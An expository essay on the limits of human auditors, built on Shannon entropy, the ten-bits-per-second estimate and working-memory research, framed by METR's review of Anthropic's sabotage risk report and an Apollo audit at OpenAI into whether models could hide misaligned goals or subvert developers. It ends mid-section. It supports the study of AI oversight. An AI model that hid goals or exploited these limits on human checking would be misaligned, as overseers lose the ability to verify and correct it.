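# How much can human auditors verify? Limits on reading, memory and checking

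## What is being asked, and how information is measured

People learn much of what they know about complicated systems from explanations that others wrote, such as an engineer's safety case for a reactor, a firm's financial statements or a mathematician's proof. An explanation may be any text, diagram, proof or program offered as an account of how something works or why a claim is true. An auditor is a person who must judge whether such an account is correct. Researchers have measured how fast people take in words, how much they can keep in mind and how long they need to test each step. These measurements put some bound on how large an explanation one person, or a team, can verify in realistic time.

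The question matters today because of artificial intelligence, where the explanation may concern what a system is aiming at. On 11 February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a small team at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, a draft report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that the model was unlikely to have dangerous misaligned goals, meaning stable aims contrary to those its developers intended, and very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the company's tests. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the team asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft of its judgement on 25 February. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and the team delivered its updated review the next day. The team agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned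 actions was very low but not negligible. It answered "uncertain" on the narrower claim that the model could not have hidden bad goals.

A few people managed this in about three weeks. If Anthropic's account had been a hundred times as long, the same people, given the same time, could have said very little from their own examination about whether it was correct. The limit lies somewhere between those sizes, and finding it requires a unit for the size of an account and a clear idea of what it means to judge one.

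### Bits, entropy and redundancy

Pages are a poor unit of information because a page of boilerplate gives a reader less to absorb than a page of close argument. The American engineer Claude Shannon founded information theory, which provides a better unit. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and measured its information by the logarithm of the size of the set. He chose the logarithm partly because it fits the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) illustrates this with the parlour game Twenty Questions. The answer to each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the number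 of candidates, so twenty answers, which give 20 bits, identify one thing among 2²⁰, or about a million.

Possibilities are seldom equally likely, and a likely outcome tells the receiver less than an unlikely one. Entropy takes account of this. If a source produces symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which is the average information, in bits, that each symbol carries. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none. Redundancy is the share of a source's capacity that its predictability uses up: one minus the ratio of the entropy to the greatest entropy that the same symbols could have.

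English is highly redundant. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or 4.76, bits. Accounting for the unequal frequencies of letters lowers the figure to 4.03. Using the frequencies of letter pairs lowers it to 3.32, of triples to about 3.1, and of whole words to 2.14. The available frequency tables went little further, but a reader clearly uses much more than the last few letters to predict the next one.

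In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon got around the difficulty by using people as the measuring instrument, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics. He asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, guessing at each character until they got it right. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject needed one guess for 79 of them and more than five for only eight. If each character is replaced by the number of guesses it took, an exact twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the passage from the numbers alone. The numbers therefore contain all the information in the text, and they are much easier to analyse because most of them are 1.

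From such counts Shannon derived upper and lower bounds on the entropy. Let qᵢ be the share of characters that the subject gets on the i-th guess. The entropy per character is at most −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, and for an ideal guesser it is at least Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and the bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits. Shannon summarized this as roughly one bit per letter and a redundancy of roughly 75 per cent. These estimates rested on little evidence. The samples all came from one biography of Jefferson, with 100 for each condition, and Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error. He had also proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, though he gave reasons to think it also holds for human guessers.

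Later estimates have mostly been similar. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists 1.25 to 1.35 bits per character from Cover and King, who had subjects gamble on the next letter; 1.46 from data compression; and 1.77 from a string-matching method that Kontoyiannis applied to a million characters by one author. Language models can also be used for Shannon's game, since they work by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Averaging −log₂ of the probability that a model gave to what actually came next gives an upper bound on the entropy. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) did this for 925 short stories in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*. Their result converts to about 3.7 bits per word-piece, which is close to one bit per character at three to four characters a piece.

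The information in each character, roughly one bit, varies with the length of the preceding context and with genre. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, obtained values within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context, but the values kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off on general web text. The later pages of a long document therefore carry slightly less information per character than its opening. Poetry carried more information per character than web pages or encyclopaedia articles in their measurements, and Shannon's subjects guessed less accurately on newspapers and scientific work than on ordinary literary prose, so a technical report probably carries somewhat more than one bit per character.

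Whether a human or an AI wrote the text seems to matter less, which is relevant when AI systems write explanations of AI systems. In *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the same estimator gave 0.77 bits per character for human long-form prose and 0.74 for prose by GPT-5. This is limited evidence because it covers only one method and one kind of prose.

A memo of 1,000 words, at five characters a word, has 5,000 characters. A plain text file uses 8 bits for each character, so the memo takes up about 40,000 bits on a disk. At one bit per character, it contains about 5,000 bits of information. The other 35,000 bits are there because the file's simple code ignores how predictable English is. Shannon's estimate ranges from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, which puts the memo's information between 3,000 and 6,500 bits. An error of about a factor of two in either direction is tolerable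 for a question whose answers may differ by factors of a thousand.

A more serious shortcoming of a bit count is that it ignores meaning. Shannon stated at the outset that messages often have meaning, but that it is irrelevant to the engineering problem of transmitting them. Deleting the word "not" from the memo's main sentence reverses its conclusion but hardly changes its information content. The bit count measures how much an auditor has to take in, but not whether the memo is true or how hard it would be to find out.

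### Effective length

The figure of 5,000 bits assumes a reader who knows English well and has no special knowledge of the memo's topic. Another reader may need far fewer. In Shannon's simplest version of the game, the player guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly on the first try, and Shannon wrote out only the 40 missed characters, with a dash for each of the others. A twin who guessed in exactly the same way could recover the whole passage from that, while a stranger would find it close to gibberish.

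His earlier paper gives the general result. H(y) is the uncertainty about a message y, and Hₓ(y) is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows x. Hₓ(y) is never larger than H(y), and it is smaller unless x and y are independent. If x is what a reader already knows and y is an explanation, the explanation's effective length for that reader is the number of bits the reader still needs, given x, to take it in.

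The effective length of an explanation is defined only for a specified reader. Suppose an argument contains the line "By the central limit theorem, the sample mean is approximately normal," which has about 70 characters. A statistician understands it at once and probably expected it, so at one bit per character or less, its effective length for her is below 70 bits. A novice has to learn what a random variable is, what variance measures, what "approximately normal" means, why averages behave this way, and when they don't. A patient textbook might take ten pages, or 5,000 words, to explain all this, which is about 25,000 bits at one bit per character. The line's effective lengths for the two readers therefore differ by a factor of several hundred.

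Prior knowledge shortens an explanation only where it is correct. If a predictor's expectations differ from the true pattern, as Zhong and colleagues note of language models, the measured number of bits per symbol is higher than the true entropy. Similarly, an auditor with a mistaken picture of how an AI system works needs a longer explanation, because the mistake has to be corrected first. This matters for recent AI systems because there are few established theorems about them that an author could name in one line.

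The statistician needs only one line because someone has already gone through a proof of the theorem. She may have done it herself as a student, or she may be relying on other people whose competence she has never had reason to doubt. The bit count is the same in either case.

### Reading, understanding, checking and trusting

A sentence in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 illustrates the difference. Anthropic wrote that none of 16 employees in an internal survey believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling. Reading that takes a few seconds. Understanding it takes somewhat longer, because the reader has to know what an entry-level researcher does at such a company and see that the sentence is the main evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do unaided. Someone who has understood it can restate it, explain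 its place in the argument and draw consequences from it, but still not know whether it fairly summarizes what the employees thought.

METR's reviewers checked the "none of 16" claim against the system card, the technical document that Anthropic publishes alongside a model. They found that five people had originally answered otherwise. Three had thought such a replacement likely, and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. The reviewers suspected that the follow-up might have put pressure on the five, but they could not tell how much without a detailed description of it. Checking one sentence had led them to a second document and then to a question about survey method that they could not settle. A reader who accepts "none of 16" without checking is relying on Anthropic's word.

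METR scored these matters separately. For the report's overall conclusion, it rated the information sufficient, found significant issues with the analytical rigour, and agreed with the conclusion. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of another Anthropic report that dealt with automated research, and the gap between the report's support for its conclusion and METR's agreement was wider. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own evaluations. An auditor can thus accept a conclusion without having verified the explanation offered for it. Verifying an explanation means checking it and thereby reaching a justified judgement that it is correct.

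No auditor checks everything, so audits ordinarily involve some trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels the auditors rely heavily on information that the company supplies, and at the highest they could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the upper two levels are not yet feasible. The terms of a later arrangement between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, also separate what the company vouches for from what the auditors check. A team of six from Apollo is to spend four months inside OpenAI examining four claims, including that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms under which Apollo may publish what employees tell it only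 if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The public therefore has to trust OpenAI's attestation in the first case and Apollo's checking in the second.

Much of the argument over such arrangements concerns access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the outside assessors could see the company's internal messages. Lack of access is a real constraint, but a better contract could remove it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has said assessors may receive source code, training data and documentation according to need. Even with all of that material and every internal message, there would still be only six assessors, with four months to do the work.

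The question is how large an explanation a person can check. An auditor has to read and understand a claim before checking it, and has to take on trust whatever they leave unchecked. Even with full access and an honest author, the auditor is limited by how fast they can take in information, how much they can hold in mind at once, and how fast they can check a claim once they understand it.

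## The estimate of ten bits per second

The best-known estimate of how much information a person can handle is ten bits per second. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, based it on a review of measurements from most of a century and published it in *Neuron* in December 2024. For comparison, the download rate of a typical American home is about 262 million bits per second (New York Times, 2024). Whether the estimate applies directly to auditors depends on what Zheng and Meister counted. If it does, dividing the length of an explanation in bits by ten gives the number of seconds one person needs to take it in.

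### Counting the actions that matter

The entropy of a person's behaviour reflects how many different things the person might have done, and it depends on how finely an observer measures. Someone who records the position of a scratching finger to the nearest centimetre will distinguish a few possibilities, while someone who records it to the nearest micron will distinguish thousands. Zheng and Meister therefore measure behaviour in relation to a definite task. For a typist copying a manuscript, two different keystrokes count as different actions because they produce different text. Striking a key after 91 milliseconds rather than 92 leaves the text unchanged, so they treat that variation as noise. They also ignore the typist's yawns and blinks, which would add very little entropy.

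They express this with Shannon's entropy. Let A stand for what the person does in the next second and C for the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. The information rate is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) measures an observer's uncertainty about the action beforehand. H(A|C) measures the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the context completely, which comes from variation unrelated to the task. The difference between them is the person's behavioural throughput, the number of bits per second that distinguish the task-relevant actions they performed from the alternatives. Someone holding the manuscript could predict every keystroke of a typist who makes no errors, so H(A|C) is zero and the throughput equals H(A). Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the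 next second, and a choice among 1,000 possibilities carries about 10 bits.

The same figure follows from typing speed. An advanced typist manages 120 words per minute, which is two words, or ten characters, per second. At Shannon's rough value of one bit per character, that makes 10 bits per second. Treating every key as equally likely would give nearly five times as much, but typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters. *The transmission sense of information* (2008) independently calculates 11.7 bits per second for the same typing speed, using 4.5 letters per word and 1.3 bits per letter. According to *Information Theory and Language*, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii collected more than 100,000 guesses from 683 people and estimated about 1.4 bits per character, or 1.22 when they kept only the most successful guessing. At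 1.4 bits per character, the typist would reach 14 bits per second.

To test whether slow movement explains the low rate, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information before they move. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's Cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or 2⁶⁵ (the preprint gives the exponent as 16, a misprint), so memorizing the arrangement means taking in 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to divide their time about equally between looking and turning, whereas turning should take much longer if movement were the main obstacle.

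A cuber has to remember the arrangement for only about ten seconds, but memory contests require much longer. In speed cards, contestants study a shuffled deck for as long as they like and recall its order five minutes after they first saw it. A deck of 52 cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the record holder in 2018 studied it for 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. In another event, contestants study pages of random zeros and ones for five minutes, then have fifteen minutes to write them down. Each digit carries one bit, so the record of 1,467 digits is 4.9 bits per second. All these rates belong to champions with long training in one narrow skill, and most people would do much worse.

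The table lists all the rates that Zheng and Meister collected, from lowest to highest. The last column shows whether the person was mainly taking in information, producing it, or doing both at once.

| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the figure | Intake or output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | Intake |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 | Reaction times with 2 to 10 lamps | Both |
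| Tetris | about 7 | Placements of pieces by strong players | Both |
| Typing English | 10 | 120 words per minute, 1 bit per character | Both |
| StarCraft, a strategy game | 10 | Actions per minute by a professional | Both |
| Aimed arm movements | 10–12 | Speed and accuracy in short bursts | Output |
| Studying a cube before a blindfold solve | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | Intake |
| Listening to English | about 13 | 160 words per minute, 1 bit per character | Intake |
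| Studying a deck of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | Intake |
| Reading English | 28–45 | Letters per pause of the eyes, 1 bit per letter | Intake |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 | Objects named after half a second of viewing | Intake |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 | Syllables per second times bits per syllable | Output |

The rates span a factor of ten, and some are less certain than they appear. For StarCraft, the article's appendix gives 16.7 bits per second, but its table lists 10. For Tetris, the appendix assumes that a piece can land in 36 ways, which is worth 5.2 bits, and that players place three or four pieces per second. Those inputs give 15 to 20 bits per second, not 7. Zheng and Meister consider the estimates accurate to within about a factor of two, which is enough to show the gap between behaviour and the senses. They calculate that the six million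 colour receptors in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. That is over a hundred million times the rate of behaviour, so no error in the table could close the gap. An auditor needs a more accurate estimate, because an explanation that takes one day to read at 25 bits per second would take a working week if the right rate is 5.

### Why listening, speech and reading disagree

The table lists listening at 13 bits per second and speech at 39, even though listeners can usually follow speakers. The figures differ because they are based on different models of how predictable language is.

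For listening, Zheng and Meister used 160 words per minute, the recommended speed for narrating instructional material in English, and again assumed one bit per character. The speech figure comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019), which compared how fast different languages convey information. The researchers recorded 170 people reading the same 15 short texts in 17 languages, 240,000 syllables in all, and measured how many syllables each person produced per second. They used separate collections of written text to estimate the information in each syllable, which ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable spoke faster. Multiplying syllables per second by bits per syllable gave an average of 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

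The multiplication is sound, but the estimate of information per syllable uses very little context: only the preceding syllable, and only if it is in the same word. The first syllable of every word is treated as though the listener had heard nothing before it, whereas Shannon's subjects could use the previous hundred letters. Coupé and colleagues had only lists of word frequencies for several languages. Using the same measure for every language was enough to compare them, but that measure leaves in much of the redundancy that Shannon's method removes. For a narrator at 160 words per minute, 39 bits per second would be about 3 bits per character, close to the 3.1 that Shannon obtained from the frequencies of letter triples. The comparison is approximate because the team cut out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds, and so measured faster speech than a listener normally hears.

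Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the true rate for speech is lower than 39 bits per second. In *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison*, Moore (2025) says the 39 bits are for speech sounds and cites Bergey and DeDeo's estimate of about 13 bits per second for words. That matches the figure for listening.

For reading, Zheng and Meister do use one bit per character, and their result is high because of the speed they assume. Their Appendix A says that a reader's eyes rest for 200 to 250 milliseconds between jumps and take in seven to nine letters at each rest. Seven letters in 250 milliseconds is 28 letters per second, and nine letters in 200 milliseconds is 45, or roughly 340 to 540 words per minute. The calculation leaves out the time spent on the jumps themselves and on rereading. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar,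 2026) cites a usual speed of 238 words per minute for non-fiction. At that speed and one bit per character, a reader takes in about 20 bits per second. Speed readers can get through 700 words per minute, but they understand less, so not every letter they pass should count as information received.

If English carries one bit per character, people at ordinary speeds take in about 13 bits per second when listening and about 20 when reading. These figures are more useful for estimating an auditor's time than the 39 or the 45.

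### Older experiments, and "conscious" bits

Psychologists began measuring human information rates soon after Shannon published his theory. In an experiment by W. E. Hick in 1952, between two and ten lamps flashed in random order, and the participant pressed the key that matched each flash. A choice between two lamps is worth 1 bit, and a choice among ten is worth 3.3. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment in 1953 and found that reaction time rose in a straight line with the number of bits. Over thousands of trials the rate stayed at about 5 bits per second, so a choice among eight lamps, worth 3 bits, takes about 0.6 seconds. Paul Fitts had people move their forearms rapidly between small targets, and well-practised participants reached 10 to 12 bits per second in bursts of about twenty seconds. Changing the demands on speed or accuracy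 made little difference to the rate.

*Human information processing in complex networks* (2019) reports experiments similar to the lamp experiments, but with long sequences of stimuli in which some steps were easier to predict than others. Each extra bit of surprise lengthened people's reactions by 32 milliseconds. Converting that figure to 31 bits per second overstates throughput, because it leaves out the fixed time that every response takes. A second result is more relevant to auditors. Even when every step carried the same number of bits, reaction times varied with the overall pattern of the sequence. How long people take depends on what they have come to expect, as well as on the information in the source.

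Many popular accounts instead put conscious processing at about 40 bits per second. Xie and Alanwar trace this number to a table by Zimmermann from the 1980s, which Nørretranders later popularised. The table lists ten million bits per second for vision, a million for touch, and at most about 40 for everything a person processes consciously. Xie and Alanwar also report a newer estimate by Weisser of about 52 bits per second for cognition. They consider all such numbers accurate to about an order of magnitude, which would make 10 and 40 roughly consistent.

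Behavioural throughput and conscious processing are still different quantities. An experimenter can calculate throughput from what a person does, without knowing anything about the person's awareness. Every key a practised typist strikes counts, even though the typist strikes many of them without thinking. A smell or a passing worry doesn't count if it changes nothing the person does, however vividly they are aware of it. To measure conscious processing, a researcher would need an independent test of what the person was aware of, which is much harder to construct than a test of whether they pressed the right key. Commentators often conflate the two quantities. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that nature seems to have "built a speed limit into our conscious thoughts", but Zheng and Meister measured a limit on performance in tasks with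 right answers.

### What the estimate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates about 465 bits per second for posture alone, based on 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times per second.

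That number is far too high, for the same reason that counting keys overstates a typist's rate. Knees and hips don't move independently, and a tenth of a second after any posture only a few others are likely. Sauerbrei's objection doesn't depend on that number, though. By Zheng and Meister's rule, a variation in behaviour counts if it matters to the task. A small shift of weight that keeps a walker upright on rough ground matters to walking, but their table has no entry for walking. They do discuss unconscious processing, but mainly how much the brain unconsciously learns from the environment. Researchers once raised kittens among vertical stripes, which altered the wiring of their visual systems. Zheng and Meister calculate that a kitten that had learned the new range of orientations perfectly, 40 degrees instead of 180, would have acquired about 2 bits. This is a good argument about slow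 learning, but it doesn't address the control of movement.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why both sides may be right. A person solving a Rubik's Cube decides a few times per second which face to turn. Each turn then requires fast, detailed control of finger placement, grip and muscle coordination, with correction by touch. The estimate of ten bits per second counts only the decisions. On this account, sentences carry few bits for a similar reason. Speaker and listener already share a language and a situation, so a few words can bring a lot to mind.

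The dispute has little bearing on audits. The brain controls balance and posture while a person reads, but that doesn't help the person judge an argument. Experienced auditors may sense that something is wrong before they can explain why, and much of that process may be unconscious, but they still have to look at the sentence that prompts it.

A more serious worry here is that the rate depends on what counts as getting the task right. Zheng and Meister discuss an artist who drew an entire city after a 45-minute helicopter flight. They suppose that he reproduced 1,000 buildings and chose the correct style for each from 1,000 possible styles. That would be 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second. The number of styles is an assumption, but because the measure is logarithmic, a million possible styles would only double the rate. The number of things that have to be right matters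 more. If every window had to be in its place, the same flight would yield many times as many bits, although the artist did not in fact get all the details right.

The same choice arises when somebody reads a report. A reader who wants the gist needs perhaps a few sentences' worth of information, but an auditor who wants to notice a missing "not" needs nearly all the information in the text. The rates for listening and reading in the table measure how fast the words are delivered. They assume that a comfortable listener or reader receives the words, and nobody had to reproduce the text. An auditor works to a much stricter standard, so these rates are probably somewhat too high for auditing.

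### Whether a faster interface would help

Elon Musk has argued that people are slow only because their fingers are. His company Neuralink implants electrodes in the brain to create a faster connection to computers. Zheng and Meister predict that such a connection would carry about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. The implants they review are slower than that, though valuable to people who can't speak or write. One system decodes the handwriting that a paralysed person intends to produce, at 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second. Another decodes attempted speech at up to 62 words per minute, about half the speed of the typist.

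Jiang distinguishes three quantities that are often called "bandwidth": the signals an implant can record, the brain states software can tell apart in those signals, and the information the user selects and confirms as something they mean to express. More electrodes increase the amount of recorded signal and may reduce errors and delays, but they need not make a person form the next intention any faster. Jiang still treats the matter as open, because all the existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies and so cannot rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. The equal split between looking and turning among cubers is some evidence against such a stream, but it comes from a single kind of task.

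An auditor would need the opposite sort of device, one that put an explanation into the brain faster than the eyes do. It's hard to see what obstacle this would remove, since Zheng and Meister estimate the capacity of the optic nerve at up to 100 million bits per second, and a reader uses about 20. Jiang argues that nobody could upload a skill such as playing the piano, because it depends on the particular hands, muscles and practice of the person who has it. But Jiang expressly excludes purely factual knowledge from this argument, and an explanation consists largely of such knowledge. Uploading an explanation may therefore still be possible, but neither article describes a device that has done it.

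### Whether the estimate limits an auditor at all

An auditor's verdict on whether an explanation is correct is a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit. At ten bits per second, a person could deliver ten such verdicts every second. A written opinion of 2,000 words contains about 10,000 bits, and an advanced typist could copy it out in 17 minutes. Typing therefore accounts for little of the time in a three-week audit.

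A low rate of output also doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was slow. A person who thinks for an hour and then says "no" has produced one bit in 3,600 seconds, however much they worked out in that time. Measuring only the output would also miss almost all of the computation in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that Zheng and Meister mention to make a different point. AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, so its answer is worth 10 bits, but it reaches that answer by processing an image of 1.2 million bits through 650,000 artificial neurons.

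Zheng and Meister do have evidence that deliberate thought is limited to one thing at a time. Chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although considering several at once would be a great advantage under time pressure. A person who faces two tasks together delays the second until the first is under way. At a noisy party, people can follow one conversation and lose the rest. Meister told Scientific American that why the brain can do only one thing at a time remains an important unanswered question. This implies that an auditor won't read a document on a second screen in parallel with one on the first. But neither this evidence nor the estimate of ten bits per second shows how long each step of an argument takes.

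The estimate limits how fast an auditor can take in information. To judge an explanation by examining it, an auditor must take in everything the verdict depends on. If an error could be anywhere in the text, that means all of it, apart from what the auditor already knows. Let L be the effective length of the explanation for that auditor, in bits, and r the rate at which the auditor takes in information, in bits per second. Reading the explanation then takes at least L/r seconds, and testing its claims takes additional time. This bound assumes that no smaller part of the explanation can substitute for the whole, which is sometimes false.

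The relevant entries in the table are therefore those that measure how fast people take in information. The rates for speech and aimed movements measure output instead. Typing, video games and the lamp experiments combine intake with a response, so they show what a person can sustain while doing both. The remaining relevant entries are the cube, the cards, the binary digits, listening, reading and object recognition.

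The contest and language figures have opposite weaknesses. Contestants had to reproduce random material exactly, so there is little doubt about how many bits they acquired. But they were champions, and memorising a deck of cards isn't much like understanding an argument. The listening and reading figures come from ordinary people taking in the right kind of material, but nobody checked whether they took in every bit. Both groups of figures fall between about 5 and 20 bits per second, which is reassuring because they could have gone wrong in quite different ways.

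The remaining entry, for recognising objects, looks like an exception. It comes from a 1956 study by George Sziklai, in which 50 people saw a frame of 16 line drawings for half a second. All of them recognised at least one object, most recognised two, and only one person recognised three. If people know about 1,000 common nouns for things that can be drawn, naming one of them conveys about 10 bits, and two in half a second gives 40 bits per second. (The appendix uses 20 bits per object, which would need a vocabulary of a million.) The half second covers only the viewing, and people may have needed longer to work out what they had seen. For auditors, the more useful result is that most of the 16 drawings went unnamed. A diagram can make one odd feature visible at a glance, which may be just what an auditor needs, but a glance is a very poor way to verify everything in the diagram.

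People tend to think that they take in more than ten bits per second. Everyday vision seems sharp throughout, but the eye's resolution falls steeply within a few degrees of the centre of gaze. Zheng and Meister suggest testing this by fixing on one letter of a page and counting how many letters on either side are still recognisable. There is also no good evidence that some people have photographic memory. Anyone who did would easily win memory contests, but the champions stay near 10 bits per second. A 1970 report described a person who seemed to retain random dot patterns at about 100 bits per second, but no supporting reports followed.

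Ten bits per second is a convenient figure from the middle of the intake measurements, not a strict maximum. At that rate, a 1,000-word memo of 5,000 bits would take a little over eight minutes to take in, but an ordinary reader finishes it in about half that time. Perhaps readers absorb only part of what their eyes pass over, or perhaps the estimate is too low by a factor of two, which is within the error that Zheng and Meister allow. At 5 bits per second, the rate for random digits, the memo would take about 17 minutes. The fastest of these rates is four times the slowest, but the estimate is still useful because the explanations in question may differ in length by a factor of a thousand. One person would need a much faster rate than those in the table to take in a very long explanation, and no one has been shown to take in text at 1,000 bits per second.

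The contests also show that how much people can take in depends on having a way to store it. Memory champions usually imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and leaving each card or group of digits at a place along the way, then retrace the route to recall them. This method takes long practice, and it preserves the order of the items but does not show how they relate to one another. An auditor has to relate items, for example by comparing a claim on page 40 of an explanation with one on page 3.

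## Working memory: how much an auditor can hold in mind

Working memory is the small store of items that a person can keep active and use at one time. An auditor needs it to notice that a claim on page 40 contradicts one on page 3, because both claims must be in mind at once. Extra time lets a slow reader finish a long document, but it helps much less when an auditor has to weigh more things together than working memory can hold.

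### From seven items to four

The best-known figure for how much people can hold in mind is seven, which comes from "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two", a paper the American psychologist George Miller published in 1956. Miller reviewed experiments on judgement and on memory that both gave numbers near seven, but he argued that the similarity was misleading.

When listeners heard a tone and had to say which of a known set it was, they seldom confused four pitches but often confused five or more. However many pitches were in the set, their answers conveyed at most about 2.5 bits, enough to tell six pitches apart. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness and 1.9 for the saltiness of water. Memory for lists did not have a fixed limit in bits. People who heard a list read out at one item per second could repeat about seven decimal digits, which at 3.3 bits each come to 23 bits. A 23-bit limit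 would have allowed the same people only two or three words drawn at random from a list of 1,000, since each word carries about 10 bits, but they recalled about five. They recalled about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each.

Miller concluded that judgements of this kind are limited by the number of bits, whereas immediate memory is limited by the number of items, almost regardless of how many bits each item carries. He called these items chunks, meaning groups of elements familiar enough for a person to handle as one unit. Someone learning Morse code first hears each dot and dash separately, then letters, and later whole words. One of Miller's examples was Sidney Smith, a psychologist who trained himself to rename groups of binary digits as single digits. Smith could remember 12 of the new digits, so when each stood for three binary digits, he could repeat 36 binary digits. With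 larger groups he reached about 40, while people without the training managed nine. Miller suspected that the number seven recurred in these findings only by coincidence.

People who recall seven digits may not be holding seven chunks. They may store 1, 9, 4, 5 as a single year, and they can remember more of a list by repeating it under their breath. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan collected results from conditions that make grouping and rehearsal difficult. Experimenters can present too many items at once for people to group them, or have people repeat an irrelevant word aloud to prevent rehearsal. Cowan argued that the limit under such conditions is three to five chunks, and that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device.

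To identify chunks more directly, Cowan and his colleagues later taught people new groups of items before testing their memory. They found that capacity stayed constant when they counted it in chunks. *The Magical Mystery Four*, Cowan's later review, puts the capacity of the central store at three to five meaningful items for young adults. Theorists who model problem solving have reached a similar number. When they let working memory capacity vary to fit the data, it tends to settle at about four.

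*The magic number four* (2001), a commentary on Cowan's article, challenges his account with a result from the psychologist Saul Sternberg. When people hold a few items in mind and have to say whether a new item is among them, they take longer to answer with each additional item they hold. If everything within the limit were equally available at once, the time should not rise. Cowan distinguishes a limited-capacity focus of attention from other temporary stores whose contents fade with time, and some researchers doubt that temporary storage is a separate thing at all. Most of this debate matters little to an auditor, but the Sternberg result suggests that working with three items in mind takes longer than working with two, even when both are well within the limit.

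Cowan's review gives an example close to an auditor's work. A person reading an essay may need to hold in mind the main premise, the point of the previous paragraph, and a fact and an opinion from the current one. Once they have combined these into a single idea, they can go on. If they forget one before then, they either reread or carry on with a shallower understanding, which a careless auditor could do without noticing.

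### What counts as one item

The best evidence that people form chunks through familiarity comes from chess. Adriaan de Groot had found that masters could reconstruct a position from a real game after looking at it for five seconds. William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test in the early 1970s with players of different strengths. Good amateurs replaced about half the pieces correctly, and novices about a third, or eight pieces. When the same pieces were placed on random squares, players at every level recalled only three or four. Matuschak, in *Chase and Simon*, summarises their explanation, which is that masters have an ordinary memory span but see the board in larger chunks, such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it.

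A 1996 review by Fernand Gobet and Simon, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, corrected the result slightly. They pooled the available experiments and found that experts keep a small but reliable advantage even on random boards, apparently because they recognize small familiar patterns that arise by chance. The main point still holds, since the masters' advantage shrinks from several times the novice's score to a difference so small that only a pooled analysis could establish it.

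An explanation of an unfamiliar system may look to an auditor more like a chessboard with randomly placed pieces than a position from a real game. This would reflect what the auditor has studied, not how well the explanation is written.

### How many conditions people can weigh together

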